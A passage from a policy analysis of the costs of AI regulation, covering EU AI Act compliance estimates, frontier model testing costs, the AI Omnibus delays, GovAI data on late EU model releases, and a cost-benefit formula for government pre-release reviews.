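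The dispute over small firms is more evenly balanced. Mueller's paper put the cost of one high-risk product at up to €400,000, or about 40% of the profits of a company with a turnover of €10 million. CEPS replied that he had probably added its highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to a year's maintenance at €71,400. A company that already has such a system avoids most of this cost, and one that builds it can reuse it for later products. Commission staff left the cost out of their own assessment because they believed most AI companies already had these systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That seems too optimistic about start-ups, which are the least likely to have one.

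Later estimates are no lower. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to bring a high-risk system into compliance and $100,000 a year after that. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, gives a similar range for a company with 50 workers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeats the 2021 figures of 17% and €400,000. All of these are forecasts, because the main duties on high-risk systems have not begun to apply.

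### What it costs to test a frontier model

Frontier developers have different duties and much larger budgets to pay for them. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of complying with the strictest draft rules then under discussion for general-purpose models. The estimate assumes five extra hires for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, to test each model, plus an outside evaluation and a fixed €360,000 for documents and quality management.

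| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The share falls because investment grows about 33-fold from the top row to the bottom, while the cost of compliance less than doubles. If the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would still be under 1% of the investment in the largest model, but over 13% for the smallest. The final Act's threshold for systemic risk exempts most developers in the top row.

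The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to keep the estimate low. It also left out two costs that could be large. One is protecting the model's weights against theft, which the final Act requires and which can involve rebuilding a company's computer systems. The other is the income a developer loses if testing delays the launch. For a company with AI sales of hundreds of millions of euros a month, a short delay could easily cost more than all the testing.

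### The rules that Europe has postponed

The Commission proposed simplifying its digital laws in November 2025. The part on AI, known as the AI Omnibus, passed the European Parliament on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents national governments, on 29 June, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). It took effect on 27 July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating it as a general pause.

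The Omnibus mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit checks will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, including the security duties, which the Commission began to enforce in August 2026 as planned.

The delay was partly the EU's fault. Companies were supposed to have technical standards showing them how to comply, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management. When the Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow the Act early, three-quarters of the 44 that replied complained of unclear requirements and missing guidance.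 More time will solve that problem only if the standards bodies use it to finish their work.

Critics object to the Omnibus for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission counted what companies would save but not what weaker rules might cost. For example, the Commission proposed that companies no longer have to register systems they judge exempt from the high-risk rules. This would save about €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total, but would make it harder for authorities to check those judgments.

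Ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI accounted for €222.75 million a year, by far the largest single saving for which the Commission gave a firm figure. That saving isn't evidence about the cost of security oversight.

### Why some models reach Europe late

The best evidence on delayed launches comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies.

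The longest delay for a leading model was fairly short. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the most capable model available, though programmers could use it from the start. Britain never had to wait for a model that was the world's best at the time.

GovAI found 68 delayed or missing releases and tentatively attributes 56 of them to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its rules on training models with personal data. Britain inherited much the same law from the EU, but EU regulators enforced it more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, asking policymakers to consider such delays when they design and apply AI rules.

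GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. This is encouraging for supporters of security duties, but those duties applied for only the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Companies may behave differently once they expect fines.

Individual cases fit the same pattern. Google postponed its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns, according to CEPA. Apple withheld its Siri AI assistant from European iPhones in June 2026 because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Apple complains in Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) that the European Commission rejected every compromise it offered. Euronews (2026) reports that more technology companies are now delaying or withholding features in the EU. Some launches are late for no stated reason.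 OpenAI's video model Sora reached Europe about two months after the United States, according to Euronews (2025).

A company that withholds a product also puts pressure on the regulator, so these delays are an imprecise measure of a rule's burden. Consumer and privacy groups dispute that the delays are a loss at all. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that two such groups, BEUC and noyb, argue that developers should build products that protect their users' safety and privacy.

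The EU has postponed product rules that had not yet delayed any frontier model. A second package would ease the data protection rules that had delayed such models, but it was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Security controls imposed by the US government have caused at least one serious interruption in access to frontier AI. GovAI found no public release delayed or withheld from Europe in the first five months of 2026, but in June a US order made Fable 5 unavailable to all users for 18 days. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now keep more frontier AI out of Europe than European regulation does.

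Investment figures are harder still to connect with security rules. Europe accounts for 7.5% of global AI investment, according to The Parliament Magazine, but the same article mentions high energy prices, scarce raw materials and American tariffs. In June 2026 the chip company AMD promised to invest up to £2 billion in Britain over five years, and the cloud company Nebius about £1.7 billion. Britain had no statutory duties on frontier models at the time, but it was also offering large public contracts for AI hardware, so it is unclear how much the light regulation contributed.

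### An illustration: is a two-week review worth the wait?

A government deciding whether to review a model before release can compare the harm a review would prevent with the value lost by waiting. The review is worth its delay when

p × r × H > T × V

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, r is the share of such flaws that the review catches, and H is the harm a flaw would cause. T is the delay in days, and V is the value lost each day.

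Suppose the review takes 14 days and each day of delay costs £5 million, for a total of £70 million. If a serious flaw would do £10 billion of damage and the review catches half of such flaws, the review is worth its cost when the probability of a serious flaw, p, is above 1.4%. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how the 1.4% threshold shifts when one of them changes.

| Change in the assumptions | The review pays if p is above |
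|---|---|
| No change | 1.4% |
| The delay is 30 days, the American maximum | 3% |
| Each day of delay costs £50 million | 14% |
| The review catches one flaw in ten | 7% |
| A flaw would do £1 billion of harm | 14% |
| A flaw would do £100 billion of harm | 0.14% |

People disagree about p partly because they define a serious flaw differently. AISI's testers have bypassed the safeguards of every system they have tried, so p is close to 100% if any bypass counts. But most bypasses would cause far less than £10 billion of damage. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, one of the most expensive ever, cost about $10 billion by a widely quoted White House estimate. Anyone who uses a figure that large for H must use the chance of an event on that scale for p.

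Past releases are a poor guide to that chance. None of the 375 releases that GovAI studied is known to have caused £10 billion of harm. If they were all equally risky, we could be 95% confident that p is below about 0.8%, and the review would not be worth the delay. But most of those models were far less capable than today's. If only the latest 20 are a fair guide, p could be as high as 14%. The calculation therefore gives little support for reviewing every model, but there is still a good case for reviewing the few most capable ones.

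H should include only the extra harm this model makes possible, which is small if criminals can already download a model that does the same thing. A review by one country also prevents less harm if the model is on sale everywhere else, so allies have a reason to share their tests.

V is easy to exaggerate, because customers still have the previous model while they wait and lose only the improvement. But when the new model is good at finding software flaws, defenders also lose time, and some of them may suffer attacks they could have prevented. T is only the number of days the launch slips, so it may be zero if the government tests the model while the company does its own checks.

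The formula can also make an overlong review look acceptable. Suppose p is exactly 1.4%, and a review catches 40% of serious flaws in the first week and another 10% in the second. Each week costs £35 million, but the first prevents an expected £56 million of harm and the second only £14 million. The two weeks together break even, but the government would do better to stop after one.

A company would bear little of the harm, so it could use honest estimates and still choose a shorter review than the public would want.

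### Ways to reduce the conflict

Governments can reduce the burden of oversight by applying it to fewer companies. The EU does this with a compute threshold, and the American framework does it with a test of cyber capability. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will have to follow it. It also warns that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urges the Commission to raise the threshold, take account of capabilities, or let developers contest their status quickly. The Code allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply, including exemptions from some reporting. That is reasonable for paperwork, but a small company's model can still be dangerous, so the company's size shouldn't excuse it from testing. The EU's enforcement powers are too new for anyone to know whether the threshold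 exempts the right companies.

Time limits help companies plan. Under the American limit, a developer knows it will wait at most 30 days, though officials could run out of time before they finish testing. The results are unknown because the government has kept the framework secret. Governments also need enough testers to meet a short limit. The Code's drafters recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and making its hiring more like that of Britain's AISI, with higher pay and faster recruitment.

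Staged release to trusted users lets defenders benefit while access is still limited, as they did with Mythos. GovAI lists two other staged releases from early 2026, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. GovAI found no delays in early 2026, but that finding covers only public releases. European companies that were not on the list for Mythos had no access to it, and GovAI has no figures on how many there were or what they lost.

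Sandboxes let a company try out a product under a regulator's supervision before it has to meet every rule. EU countries have until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one each, and the Commission proposed an EU-wide one from 2028, so it is too early to judge how well they work under the AI Act. They will probably help a start-up with a medical product more than a frontier developer, whose main security problem is potential misuse by large numbers of people after a model's release.

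A government can also pay companies to solve security problems. On 31 August 2026 Britain opened the first four competitions in a £100 million scheme for British AI companies, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. They cover health service productivity, more efficient computing, AI for defence, and tools for testing the security of AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre is a partner in the agent-testing competition, which could give businesses some of the assurance that American agencies say they lack. Winners keep their intellectual property, and some can get money in advance, which helps start-ups that can't wait months for payment.

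The government has not said how it will divide the £100 million among the competitions, which opened too recently to have produced results. The winners will build demonstration versions, so the better measure of success will be how many hospitals, ministries and businesses buy the finished products.
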